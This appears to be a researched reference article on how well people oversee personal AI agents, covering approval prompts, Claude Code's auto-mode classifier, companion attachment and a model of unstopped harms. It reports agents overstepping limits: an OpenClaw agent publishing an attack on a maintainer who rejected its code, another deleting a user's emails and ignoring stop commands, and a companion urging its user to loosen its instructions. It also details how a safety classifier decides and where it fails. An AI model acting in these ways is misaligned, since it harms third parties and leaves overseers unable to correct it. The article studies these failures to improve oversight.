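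Many of their remedies deliberately make reviewing take more effort. An overseer might record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before a risky approval. Other remedies save the overseer's attention by batching related actions for review and having software check anything that needs no judgment. They also suggest measuring the overseer's performance, for example by planting known errors or noting when reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant. For the longer term, they recommend regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, and keeping the overseer separate from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved.

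A lone operator can use some of these measures. Before opening Nova's list of archived emails, the operator could write down which of yesterday's messages should be on it. Mitchell and colleagues worry that measuring overseers amounts to workplace surveillance, but this matters less to someone timing their own reviews. Separating the roles is hard because the person reviewing the agent's work also wants the inbox cleared. Mitchell and colleagues also concede that users may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less. Someone who runs an agent at home for pleasure can, and probably will, turn off the friction these systems add.

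### Leaving routine approvals to a classifier

If people stop reading approval prompts, another option is to stop asking for their approval. By 12 November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, has a similar mode. Cursor's classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

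Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode decides which of an agent's actions to block. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project's own folder. Other actions go to a fast filter that errs towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to a second stage, in which the model reasons about the action before deciding whether to block it. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. After a block, the agent normally looks for a safer route. Auto mode brings in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

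The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but none of the agent's prose. Anthropic removed the prose so that an agent's arguments can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. This also protects against the problem of companion agents. If Nova's operator trusts Nova for its charm, a classifier that never receives Nova's prose won't make the same mistake. OpenClaw's automatic reviewer may work differently, so operators shouldn't assume it has this protection.

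A classifier could greatly reduce the number of commands a person has to review. Suppose 1,000 of an agent's commands include five dangerous ones. A person who reads all 1,000 prompts the way Anthropic's testers did will probably stop at most one of the five. A classifier with an 89% detection rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate will stop four or five and wrongly block about four harmless commands. If those eight or nine cases then went to the person, about half would be real dangers, and people search well when targets are that common. The rates come from different sets of commands, so this is only a rough illustration.

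The classifier does less well on actions whose danger depends on what the user wanted. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases of overeager actions by agents, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the risk but wrongly counted the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

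Yan's experiment suggests the same thing. Automated review blocked about 54% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, close to the 60% that people blocked themselves. A command to erase a disk is dangerous in almost any context, but only the operator knows whether Nova was supposed to forward a document to the accountant.

Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, and it still recommends that users check important changes themselves. The main argument for the classifier is that most users weren't reviewing carefully. This is a strong reason to use it for an operator who approves everything, but a weak one for someone who gets only five readable prompts a week and reads them.

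A classifier that looks for destructive actions will let ordinary mistakes through. If Nova archives a client's invoice, the action is reversible and stays inside the mailbox, so there is little to flag, but someone still has to find the invoice. Mitchell and colleagues include automatic checks among their own remedies, so they needn't object to the classifier itself. The disagreement is about what people do with the attention it frees. Oversight improves if the operator uses that attention to review Nova's results, but an operator who stops looking because the classifier is there has become complacent about both systems.

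Some companies have tried to make users pay more attention in a few sensitive settings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "watch mode" in OpenAI's Operator agent, which requires the user to supervise actively on sites such as email. This may not guarantee attention, because drivers learned to satisfy the hands-on-wheel reminders in cars without watching the road. A watch mode would also make an agent much less useful for sorting mail overnight.

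### Approving the plan

Another way to reduce prompts is to have the person approve a plan before the agent starts. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, and plans are written in ordinary language. Many operators who would approve a command without thinking about it would be alarmed to see the same action described as "archive everything from senders I haven't replied to."

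People may not supervise agents closely. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a system in which engineers had to approve a coding plan before the agent wrote anything, and they approved 82% of the plans. It also cites research in which reviewing a plausible plan increased misplaced trust. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and checked less afterwards.

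*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one command. For example, an operator would be right to approve Nova's plan to "file receipts and leave client mail alone." Even a careful reading of the plan wouldn't reveal the error, because it happens later, when Nova treats every PDF as a receipt.

*Waypoint* therefore keeps the approved plan and attaches evidence of what the agent did, so the user can compare the two. An operator could do this with Nova by saving Monday's plan and checking it on Friday against the list of senders whose mail Nova archived. The comparison is useful only if that list comes from the mailbox, because a list written by Nova might leave out the invoices it misfiled.

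## Hobbyists who keep agents as companions

Programmers supervise coding agents because the code has to work. The argument's first premise is about operators who value an agent's company and would miss it even if another program did the same work equally well. Such people certainly exist, but nobody knows how many. A craze in China is weak evidence that there are many, because most of that evidence rests on a figure of speech.

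### Raising a lobster

By March 2026, Chinese users of OpenClaw said they were "raising a lobster", after the software's red logo. The verb, *yǎng*, covers raising children, keeping pets and nurturing habits, according to Sinica Podcast's *Our phrase of the week is*. Owners "feed" the lobster tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and "train" it in new skills. On 6 March, nearly 1,000 people, including students, retirees and office workers, gathered outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have the company's engineers install the agent for free, Fortune (2026) reported.

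People gave mostly practical reasons for keeping agents, though the language suggests a pet. Fan Xinquan, a retired electronics worker quoted in Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026), hoped a lobster would organize his specialist knowledge better than a chatbot could. He Huifeng's *From stock tips to blind dates* lists office work, entertainment, dating and share trading among the uses, and curiosity and fear of missing out among the motives. An engineer surnamed Gao, who had named his own agent "Q" after his business, QLab, told the Taipei Times (2026) that an attacker who hijacked such an agent would gain a "master key" to its owner's digital identity.

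The craze was short. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reported that by early April many people had found that running an agent took too much time, skill and money. Semafor's *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (2026) reported on 1 September that a Chinese technology outlet was calling the lobster a "relic of the past", and that the United States now had more OpenClaw installations than China.

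Someone who gives up an agent because of the token bill probably wasn't very attached to it, and a few weeks is not long to build rapport. The people who kept theirs may be unusually fond of them, may be unusually skilled, or may just have a use for them. Some owners may also have lost interest without disconnecting the agent from their accounts. They would be supervising it worse than almost anyone, but not because they see it as a friend.

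Playful language costs nothing, so it is weak evidence of attachment. What people give up for an agent is better evidence.

### Agents as partners

*A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) reports interviews with ten women who had built or modified companion agents, adding features such as long-term memory, scheduled wake-ups and tools. Nine described the agent as a romantic partner and one as a friend and assistant. The relationships had lasted from three months to two years. Six of the women had never programmed before.

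One participant, P10, connected an email tool so that her agent could write to pen pals. Forwarding the letters herself would have been easier, but she wanted the agent to be able to "keep some things private from me". The setup exhausted her and the agent used the tool only a few times, yet she didn't regret the work. Her effort shows that she was attached to the agent, but she also planned not to read its email to real people. The interview didn't establish whether she read any of it later.

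Another participant, P9, said that once she "truly began to see him as my partner", she added a file for the agent's own wishes. She rarely interfered with its diaries. A third, P3, deleted much of her system prompt, the standing instructions to the model, at the agent's "strong suggestion" that the prompt was too controlling.

Feng and colleagues conclude that several participants limited their oversight out of respect. This is the most direct evidence so far that checking a companion can feel like prying, which was previously only a plausible guess.

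The same women also kept some firm controls. P6 let her agent order takeaway but had to confirm the spending, and she could review its routine activity afterwards. When P1's agent modified files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection, she cut its permissions to read-only, which is much stricter than OpenClaw's default. P9 stepped in when her agent revealed her occupation in a forum post.

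These women mostly seem to have guarded what could hurt them and left the rest private. A sensible supervisor might do much the same, but would also consider P10's pen pals, who could be hurt too. Feng and colleagues propose that a companion's diaries can stay private, but that its records about the user and any action that reaches outside the relationship should stay open to inspection. A private email account for the agent would not meet that standard.

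The interviews can't show how common any of this is, because Feng and colleagues found the women through public posts about their companions on one social media platform. The researchers also didn't verify what the women said about their settings. The interviews don't show whether any of the women would have checked a plain assistant more.

Feng and colleagues also read the code of twelve open-source projects, without running it. Companion and assistant software share many mechanisms, including timers that wake the model while the user is away, but use them differently. An assistant called Sentient uses this time to tidy its records about the user. A companion called pulse can explore, create something, contact the user or rest, and it saves a note about the episode even if it rests. Companion software may therefore give an owner more to read without making the agent's work easier to check,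 because a note about how the agent spent its time is not a list of the commands it ran.

A builder can also become attached to an agent intended for errands. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes Liv, an agent that Leonardo Borges built with an avatar, a phone number and a personality based on his own humour, and added to group chats with friends for two months. One friend was hurt that Liv hadn't reacted to a photo of her baby. "She's a tool, I keep telling myself", Borges writes. "She doesn't feel like one." Yet when Liv phoned a restaurant to book a table, he was still reading the call transcript when the confirmation arrived. A single anecdote from a new project proves little, but it suggests that people can be attached to an agent and still check its work.

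Researchers can measure attachment to AI, but no published survey or log study appears to have measured both how attached operators are to their agents and how often they check the agents' work. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) develops a questionnaire for emotional bonds with AI, and 81% of the 673 people in one of its samples used general-purpose AI. *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition--Affect--Conation Framework* (2026) finds that people who see OpenClaw as tailored to them tend to view it more favourably, and that people who view it more favourably tend to have a stronger intention to use it.

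### What OpenClaw users say about control

The largest study of OpenClaw users examines what they value. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw or its earlier names between 31 January and 26 April 2026. A language model selected first-person accounts of using the agent, then labelled what mattered to each writer, which part of the agent was involved and whether the concern was met. This left 73,093 posts.

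Oversight was a minor topic. The published ratios imply that logs and approvals together were the main subject of about 6% of posts, compared with 13% for the cost of running the agent. People who wrote about the effort of supervising were usually unhappy. The writer's concern was met in 29% of those posts, compared with 68% of posts about how well the agent did a task.

Ma and colleagues also read 240 excerpts closely. Some users kept expanding their agent's access, and one planned to give theirs a phone number and a debit card. Users disliked approval requests in the middle of a task, particularly when they had already approved the step or when the request appeared on a machine nobody was looking at. But they were still willing to supervise, and preferred to set limits beforehand and review results afterwards. One had a standing rule that "nothing sends without a human".

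People sometimes checked what their agents were doing because of the cost. One user discovered that they were paying for the agent's 48 scheduled checks a day. A bill is one of the few ways an operator can learn about an agent's activity without looking for it.

The study contains almost no evidence about companionship. Its coding scheme had 21 values, including privacy, autonomy and calmness, but not company or affection. Ma and colleagues left out 704 posts whose value wasn't on the list, and a post about enjoying an agent's company could be among them or under "human welfare". They also counted posts rather than people, so even a count of affectionate posts wouldn't show how many operators are fond of their agents.

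Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, watched 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw for the first time. Each student spent about 45 minutes giving the agent five tasks, with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
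|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them, though most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning a user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent did it without asking.

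The name slightly overstates the finding. The task was to have the agent write *and send* an email, and one student acknowledged having told it to send the email. After each task, the researchers also asked what had been most confusing or risky, which invites complaints. The researchers suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, rather than when the stakes are high. But in the high-stakes task the agent only checked the assignment and didn't submit it, so the comparison can't separate these explanations. Every student also did the tasks in the same order.

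Still, the students trusted the same agent more for some jobs than for others. This somewhat eases the worry that people judge an agent as a whole, although these students had used it for less than an hour. The experiment with Anthropic's testers also showed that wanting an approval prompt doesn't mean someone will read it. Experience might explain why the newcomers in Virginia asked for more prompts while the Reddit users complained about them, but the two groups may just differ in other ways.

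### The operator of MJ Rathbun

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's article about what the agent's anonymous operator said afterwards.

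The operator wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They told it to find bugs, submit fixes and blog about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. When the agent mentioned someone's comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack on Shambaugh, they told it "you should act more professional" and left it running for six more days.

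This was mainly deliberate delegation. Complacent drivers start by watching the road and gradually stop, but this operator had arranged from the beginning not to watch. "Complacency" better describes the six days, because by then the operator knew of a serious failure and did almost nothing. The blog was also a poor way to monitor the agent, because the harmful action was a blog post, which the operator could read no sooner than anyone else.

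Misplaced trust explains less of what happened, because the operator didn't trust the agent completely. They ran it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts to keep their personal data from leaking. That precaution protected only the operator. The setup lacked an approval step before publication, although a person who writes "dont ask me" might well have approved the post unread.

Curiosity is the most likely reason the operator took six days to stop the project. They described it as "a kind of social experiment" and didn't explain the delay. Shambaugh suspects the operator was too interested in the outcome to stop it sooner.

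There is little evidence of rapport between the operator and the agent. The agent's personality file called it a "scientific programming God", and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes a farewell in which the operator told the agent that "we had good intentions". That could be affection or a joke. The operator's other messages read like orders to a contractor.

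The grandiose character probably affected the agent more than it affected the operator. A model whose instructions include "Don't stand down" seems more likely to retaliate when someone rejects its code. The agent could edit the file containing that line, and the operator didn't know when the line was added. If the agent added it, the operator missed a change that mattered more than most of the code.

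All of this relies on an anonymous statement, which contains the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or knowingly allowed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. Those estimates imply a one-in-four chance that the incident wasn't a failure of supervision.

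### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts from 23 February about an OpenClaw agent that deleted her email. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on what she called her "toy inbox". Her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation to fit the model's input (compaction), which removed her instruction.

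At 6:00 pm, Meta's safety director asked her OpenClaw agent what it was doing. By 6:03 she had told it to stop three times, and it was still going. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of emails before she killed its processes.

Yue noticed the deletions as they happened, which most operators wouldn't manage, so she wasn't complacent in the sense of failing to watch. But good oversight also requires intervening in time, which she couldn't do.

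She attributed the mistake to misplaced trust, calling it a "rookie mistake" and saying she had become overconfident after weeks of success with the toy inbox. Those weeks were good evidence of how the agent handled small inboxes, but almost no evidence of how it would handle one large enough to trigger compaction, because it had never had to work under that condition.

The lack of an enforced control mattered at least as much. Yue's instruction was only a written rule. A permission setting that held every delete command for her approval would have survived compaction. She had also tried to make the agent more cautious by removing every "be proactive" instruction she could find in its files, but those were written rules too. Afterwards the agent apologized and told her it had saved another written rule in its memory, to get explicit approval before acting.

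Nothing in Yue's posts suggests rapport with the agent. She addressed it by its product name, in capitals. Her first message asked for an explanation instead of ordering it to stop, but most people would probably ask the same of any program that began behaving strangely.

### Why incidents can't settle the question

Neither case supports the worry that people supervise companion agents less. Even if an operator adored an agent and ignored it for three weeks, that would be only weak evidence, because nobody can observe whether the same person would have ignored a plain agent for even longer.

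Collecting more incidents wouldn't solve this. Suppose that 20% of operators keep companions, and that they check exactly as carefully as everyone else. Because they enjoy using their agents, they give them three times as much to do, and every agent causes the same number of incidents per task. Companion agents would then cause

(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 43%

of all incidents, more than twice their share of operators, without any extra neglect. If the press were also twice as likely to report an incident involving a companion, the share in the news would be 60%. The real values of all these numbers are unknown, including the 20%.

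Incident reports also leave out the harm that good supervision prevents. P1 made her agent read-only after it damaged her files, which may have prevented something worse, but this is public only because researchers happened to interview her. If companion owners often respond to a first failure as she did, the disasters that get reported will be the exceptions.

OpenClaw supplies a character by default, so finding one in an agent's personality file is very weak evidence of whether its operator cared for the agent. This matters after a failure, when people tend to look through the file for signs of how the operator felt.

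## An estimate of how much oversight is lost

No experiment has directly measured whether people supervise agents less when they treat them as companions, and incident reports can't show it. A calculation can still estimate how much harm a given loss of oversight would cause, and to whom. The model below is an illustration made for this reference. Nobody has fitted it to data on people who run personal agents, and some of its inputs are invented.

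### A model of unstopped harms

To stop a harmful action, an operator has to look in time, recognize the problem and then manage to stop it. Oversight quality, *q*, is the product of three probabilities:

*q* = P(looks in time) × P(recognizes it, having looked) × P(stops it, having recognized it).

If Nova's operator looks in time at half of the harmful actions, recognizes 60% of those and stops 90% of the ones they recognize, *q* is 27%. For *N* actions a month, of which a share *e* are harmful,

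unstopped harms = *N* × *e* × (1 − *q*).

Suppose Nova takes 2,000 actions a month and 0.1% of them, or two, are harmful. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An operator with the same block rates would let through 1.66 harmful actions a month at the early rate and 1.90 at the late rate. Detection falls by about 70%, but unstopped harms rise by only 14% because the operator was already missing most of them at the early rate.

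### Careful operators have more to lose

Suppose that personification reduces the quality of an operator's oversight by 16%, the fall in review accuracy that Wiles and colleagues found among managers with AI agents on their organization charts.

An operator who used to stop 80% of harmful actions now stops 67%. Unstopped harms rise from 0.40 to 0.66 a month, or by 64%. For an operator who stopped only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did overall, they rise from 1.73 to 1.77, or by 2.5%. In general, a relative loss *L* raises unstopped harms by

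*L* × *q* / (1 − *q*).

The careful operator catches four harmful actions for every one they miss, so catching 16% fewer increases their misses by 64%. The careless operator catches about one for every six they miss, so the same 16% drop increases their misses by only about 3%. Someone who approves everything already misses every harmful action, so their misses can't increase.

*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) offers a rough parallel. It fitted a model of when people rely on a robot that collects objects. On easy jobs, people nearly always relied on the robot, however much they trusted it. Trust made a difference on harder jobs, where people still sometimes stepped in.

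Even after befriending Nova, the careful operator lets through fewer than half as many harmful actions as the careless operator who feels nothing for it.

The gap between 64% and 2.5% depends on assuming that every operator loses the same proportion of their oversight. The model also requires the share of errors caught rather than F1, and among the managers that share fell by 19%, or seven percentage points. If friendship lowered every operator's share by seven points instead, unstopped harms would rise by 35% for the careful operator and 8% for the careless one, which is a smaller gap.

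### Low, middle and high cases

The low case assumes no loss of oversight, which is close to what Wiles and colleagues found across all their managers. The middle case assumes a 16% loss. The high case assumes 36%, roughly the upper end of the 95% interval for the fall in errors caught among managers with agents on the chart. The table shows unstopped harms a month for three starting levels of oversight, including the 60% that ordinary people achieved in Yan's simulated day of 18 actions.

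| Loss of oversight | Operator who stopped 13.6% | Operator who stopped 60% | Operator who stopped 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: none | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Middle: 16% | 1.77 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| High: 36% | 1.83 | 1.23 | 0.98 |

The evidence on giving an agent a name and a role favours a loss nearer the low case than the middle one, which is "middle" only in size, not in likelihood. Months of friendship could reduce oversight more than a name does, but they could also improve it by making the operator pay more attention, so the loss could be less than zero.

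### How published models compare

Nuclear engineers use a similar product. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has a method for estimating how often plant staff will fail at a necessary action. It gives the chance of failure as

1 − (1 − *P*c)(1 − *P*t),

where *P*c is the chance of failing to notice, understand, decide, act or coordinate, and *P*t is the chance of running out of time. The chance of success is therefore the chance of getting every step right multiplied by the chance of having enough time. The NRC analyses separately how one failure affects the next. That matters for Nova too, because an operator who doesn't recognize Monday's mistake will probably miss the same mistake on Tuesday.

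Inspectors can miss a problem because they don't look at it, or because they look at it and don't recognize it. In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger model inspection as a search followed by a decision. The model fitted the data well for 416 airport screeners who examined X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a bomb. The chance of finding the bomb rose quickly with time and then levelled off. After that point more time doesn't help, because the screener has seen the object and not recognized it. More time with a ledger likewise doesn't help an operator who doesn't know what a wrong tax entry looks like.

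*When Should Users Check?* (2025) addresses how often users should check an agent's work by adapting the models engineers use to schedule inspections of railway tracks and factories. It weighs the effort of confirming the agent's steps against the effort of recovering from its errors.

The closest match to the formula for unstopped harms comes from Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, who multiplies the AI's error rate by the chance of not finding an error. That chance depends on how long the person checks:

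chance of finding an error = 1 − exp(−*V*/*κ*),

where *V* is the time spent checking and *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. *Delegation and Verification under AI* uses the same curve, with the person's skill at checking in the exponent.

On this curve the first minutes of checking find the most, so a cut in checking time increases unstopped harms less than an equal cut in detection. If friendship reduced the careful operator's checking time by 16%, unstopped harms would rise by 29%, compared with 64% if it reduced detection by 16%. For the careless operator the rise would be about 2.4% either way. A drop in how often fond operators open their logs is therefore not a direct measure of lost oversight.

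People may also stop checking altogether instead of gradually checking less. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a tiny difference in checking skill can move a rational worker from checking the AI's output to not checking it at all. Suppose that 16% of careful operators stopped checking once they grew fond of their agents, and the rest carried on as before. The average loss would still be 16%, but those who stopped would go from 0.40 unstopped harms a month to 2. A survey that reported only the average would not show that increase.

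### How much better the agent would have to be

An agent that makes fewer mistakes can make up for an operator who catches fewer. Unstopped harms stay the same if

new *e* / old *e* = (1 − old *q*) / (1 − new *q*).

For the operator who slips from 80% to 67%, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.328, or 0.61. Nova's error rate would have to fall by 39%, from one action in 1,000 to about one in 1,640. For the careless operator, it would have to fall by only 2.5%. Models have improved quickly enough that a new release could plausibly achieve either reduction.

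But this assumes that the operator checks just as much after the agent improves. In Lijo's model, a person who checks optimally spends less time checking a better AI, and just as many errors per draft get through until the AI is so good that the person stops checking. If operators behave like that, Nova's next upgrade won't make up for the lost oversight.

Lijo also calculates the effect of trusting the AI too much. If a person believes its error rate is 1/*m* of the true rate, *m* times as many errors escape, as long as the person still thinks checking is worthwhile. A 64% rise in escaped errors corresponds to believing that the error rate is 39% lower than it is. If an operator wrongly believes that Nova's error rate has fallen by 39%, it would therefore take a real fall of 39% to offset the extra errors that escape.

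Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When Lijo told it one-tenth of the drafts' true error rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. This supports the logic of the model, but the behavior of a language model following a prompt about costs is poor evidence of what a person would do.

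A better agent may also get more work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. If a better model halved Nova's error rate and the operator responded by giving Nova three times as much work, the 0.66 unstopped harms would rise to 0.98.

A count of harmful actions also gives a misfiled newsletter the same weight as a leaked contract. Suppose that 95% of Nova's harmful actions take ten minutes each to deal with and the other 5% take 20 hours each. A new model halves the number of minor ones but doesn't reduce the serious ones. Harmful actions fall by 47.5%, which is more than the 39% needed to break even. But the serious ones account for 86% of the damage, so the total damage from the actions Nova attempts falls by only 7%. With the careful operator's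 oversight down by 16%, the damage that gets past the operator is 53% higher than before. If the average harmful action did twice as much damage, the error rate would have to fall by about 70% to break even.

Serious errors can be hard to see. In user studies from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read an agent's step-by-step record missed small errors with large consequences. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

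### Managers and hobbyists

The managers already had the documents in front of them, so the experiment mainly tested whether they recognized errors. A hobbyist first has to decide to open the archive on a free evening, and friendship might have its largest effect on that decision.

In the managers' experiment, 12% of the AI tool group submitted no review, which is the closest measure of not looking at all. The rate was about two points lower in the AI employee group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Calling the AI an employee evidently didn't make managers skip the review, but they had agreed to take part in a study. Hobbyists, who have no one expecting a review, may behave differently.

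Wiles and colleagues also recruited only people who reviewed documents at least quarterly, and about 60% of those surveyed had a graduate degree. Many hobbyists have never had to check anyone else's work. If they supervise less closely to begin with, losing the same proportion of that oversight does less additional harm. The managers' result is a reasonable guide to the direction of any effect on hobbyists, but a poor one to its size.

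### Paid testers and people with their own data at stake

Anthropic's testers had no files to lose, so 13.6% is probably too low for someone protecting their own mailbox. Research on searching for rare targets partly supports this. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people miss fewer rare targets when they care about the task for its own sake. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones, but rarity still affected performance more than reward did.

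High stakes don't stop people from missing rare targets either. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss targets because the targets are rare, and that researchers have found the effect hard to reduce. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that far fewer than 1% of mammograms or bags contain a target. Nova's rate of one harmful action in 1,000 is in the same range.

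In the search experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, detection fell by about a quarter when targets became rare. That drop is larger than the middle estimate for friendship, and it happens even to people who have no attachment to the system. Rarity had a similar effect in an experiment where people handled 300 emails. Attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they were more common.

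*Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as the AI becomes more accurate. Nobody pays Nova's operator to be vigilant. Their only incentive is the fear of losing something, which fades with every uneventful month.

### Drivers and people who read messages hours later

Inattention may grow over weeks with agents as it does with cars, but the test-track crash rates don't apply to agents, because operators have more than three seconds to react to most of what an agent does.

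When an operator reads Nova's messages hours after they are sent, the chance of stopping a harm depends on how long the harm can still be undone. Suppose the operator reads the messages every eight hours, and a document that Nova shares by mistake does no damage if the operator withdraws it within an hour. If mistakes are equally likely at any time, the operator will withdraw one in eight such documents in time. If the interval grows to 12 hours, that falls to one in 12, a loss of a third. The longer interval makes no difference for an invoice that the operator can refile at any time in the next week.

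By the same calculation, friendship can improve oversight. An operator who enjoys Nova's messages and reads them every four hours will catch a quarter of mistakes in time, provided that the messages reveal them.

### Rapport compared with settings, sessions and skill

The table shows the model's results for several changes, assuming two harmful actions a month in every row. The figures come from very different tasks, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

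| Change | Oversight quality | Unstopped harms a month |
|---|---|---|
| Rapport, middle case, careful operator | 80% → 67% | 0.40 → 0.66 |
| Rapport, middle case, careless operator | 13.6% → 11.4% | 1.73 → 1.77 |
| Fifty or more prompts in a session | 17% → 5% | 1.66 → 1.90 |
| Beginner instead of an advanced programmer | 57% → 17% | 0.86 → 1.66 |
| Classifier instead of the operator's approvals | 13.6% → 89% | 1.73 → 0.22 |
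| No prompts, no classifier and no later checks | 60% → 0% | 0.80 → 2.00 |

Long sessions reduce a poor supervisor's oversight by about as much as the middle case of rapport reduces a good supervisor's. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models fatigue by assuming that a reviewer is perfectly reliable up to some number of prompts, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further prompt, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 prompts, reliability at the 60th is 30%, a relative fall of 70%, which is similar to the fall among Anthropic's testers. But Turan chose the numbers without fitting them to data from people, and Anthropic's testers began at 17%, not 100%.

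Skill matters more, at least in *Looks Fine to Me*, where the table's 17% and 57% come from small groups of beginners and advanced programmers. Among the airport screeners, those who had completed about 29 hours of computer training scored 50% higher on a measure of detection than those who hadn't. The researchers disguised the absolute scores for security reasons and didn't report assigning the training at random, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. An operator would probably catch more of Nova's bookkeeping errors by learning bookkeeping than by trying to like Nova less.

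Permission settings have the largest effects in the table. But the classifier's 89% applies to obviously dangerous commands, and in Yan's experiment automated review did no better than people at stopping actions that went beyond the user's request. Replacing a careful operator with a classifier could therefore worsen oversight of the mistakes a personal agent is likely to make.

Some settings work regardless of how the operator feels about the agent. For example, Claude Code's classifier never approves sending secrets to an outside destination. To do that, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A spending limit also caps the damage from a bad purchase, even if nobody notices it for a month.

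Operators choose these settings, though, and often loosen them. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If rapport makes people more willing to do that, a single change of settings could cause far more harm than months of slightly less careful reading. If an operator who had been stopping 60% of harmful actions switched off the prompts and never checked afterwards, 1.20 more harmful actions a month would go unstopped, compared with 0.19 more from reading less carefully in the middle case. No experiment has yet tested whether people give broader permissions to an agent they have befriended.
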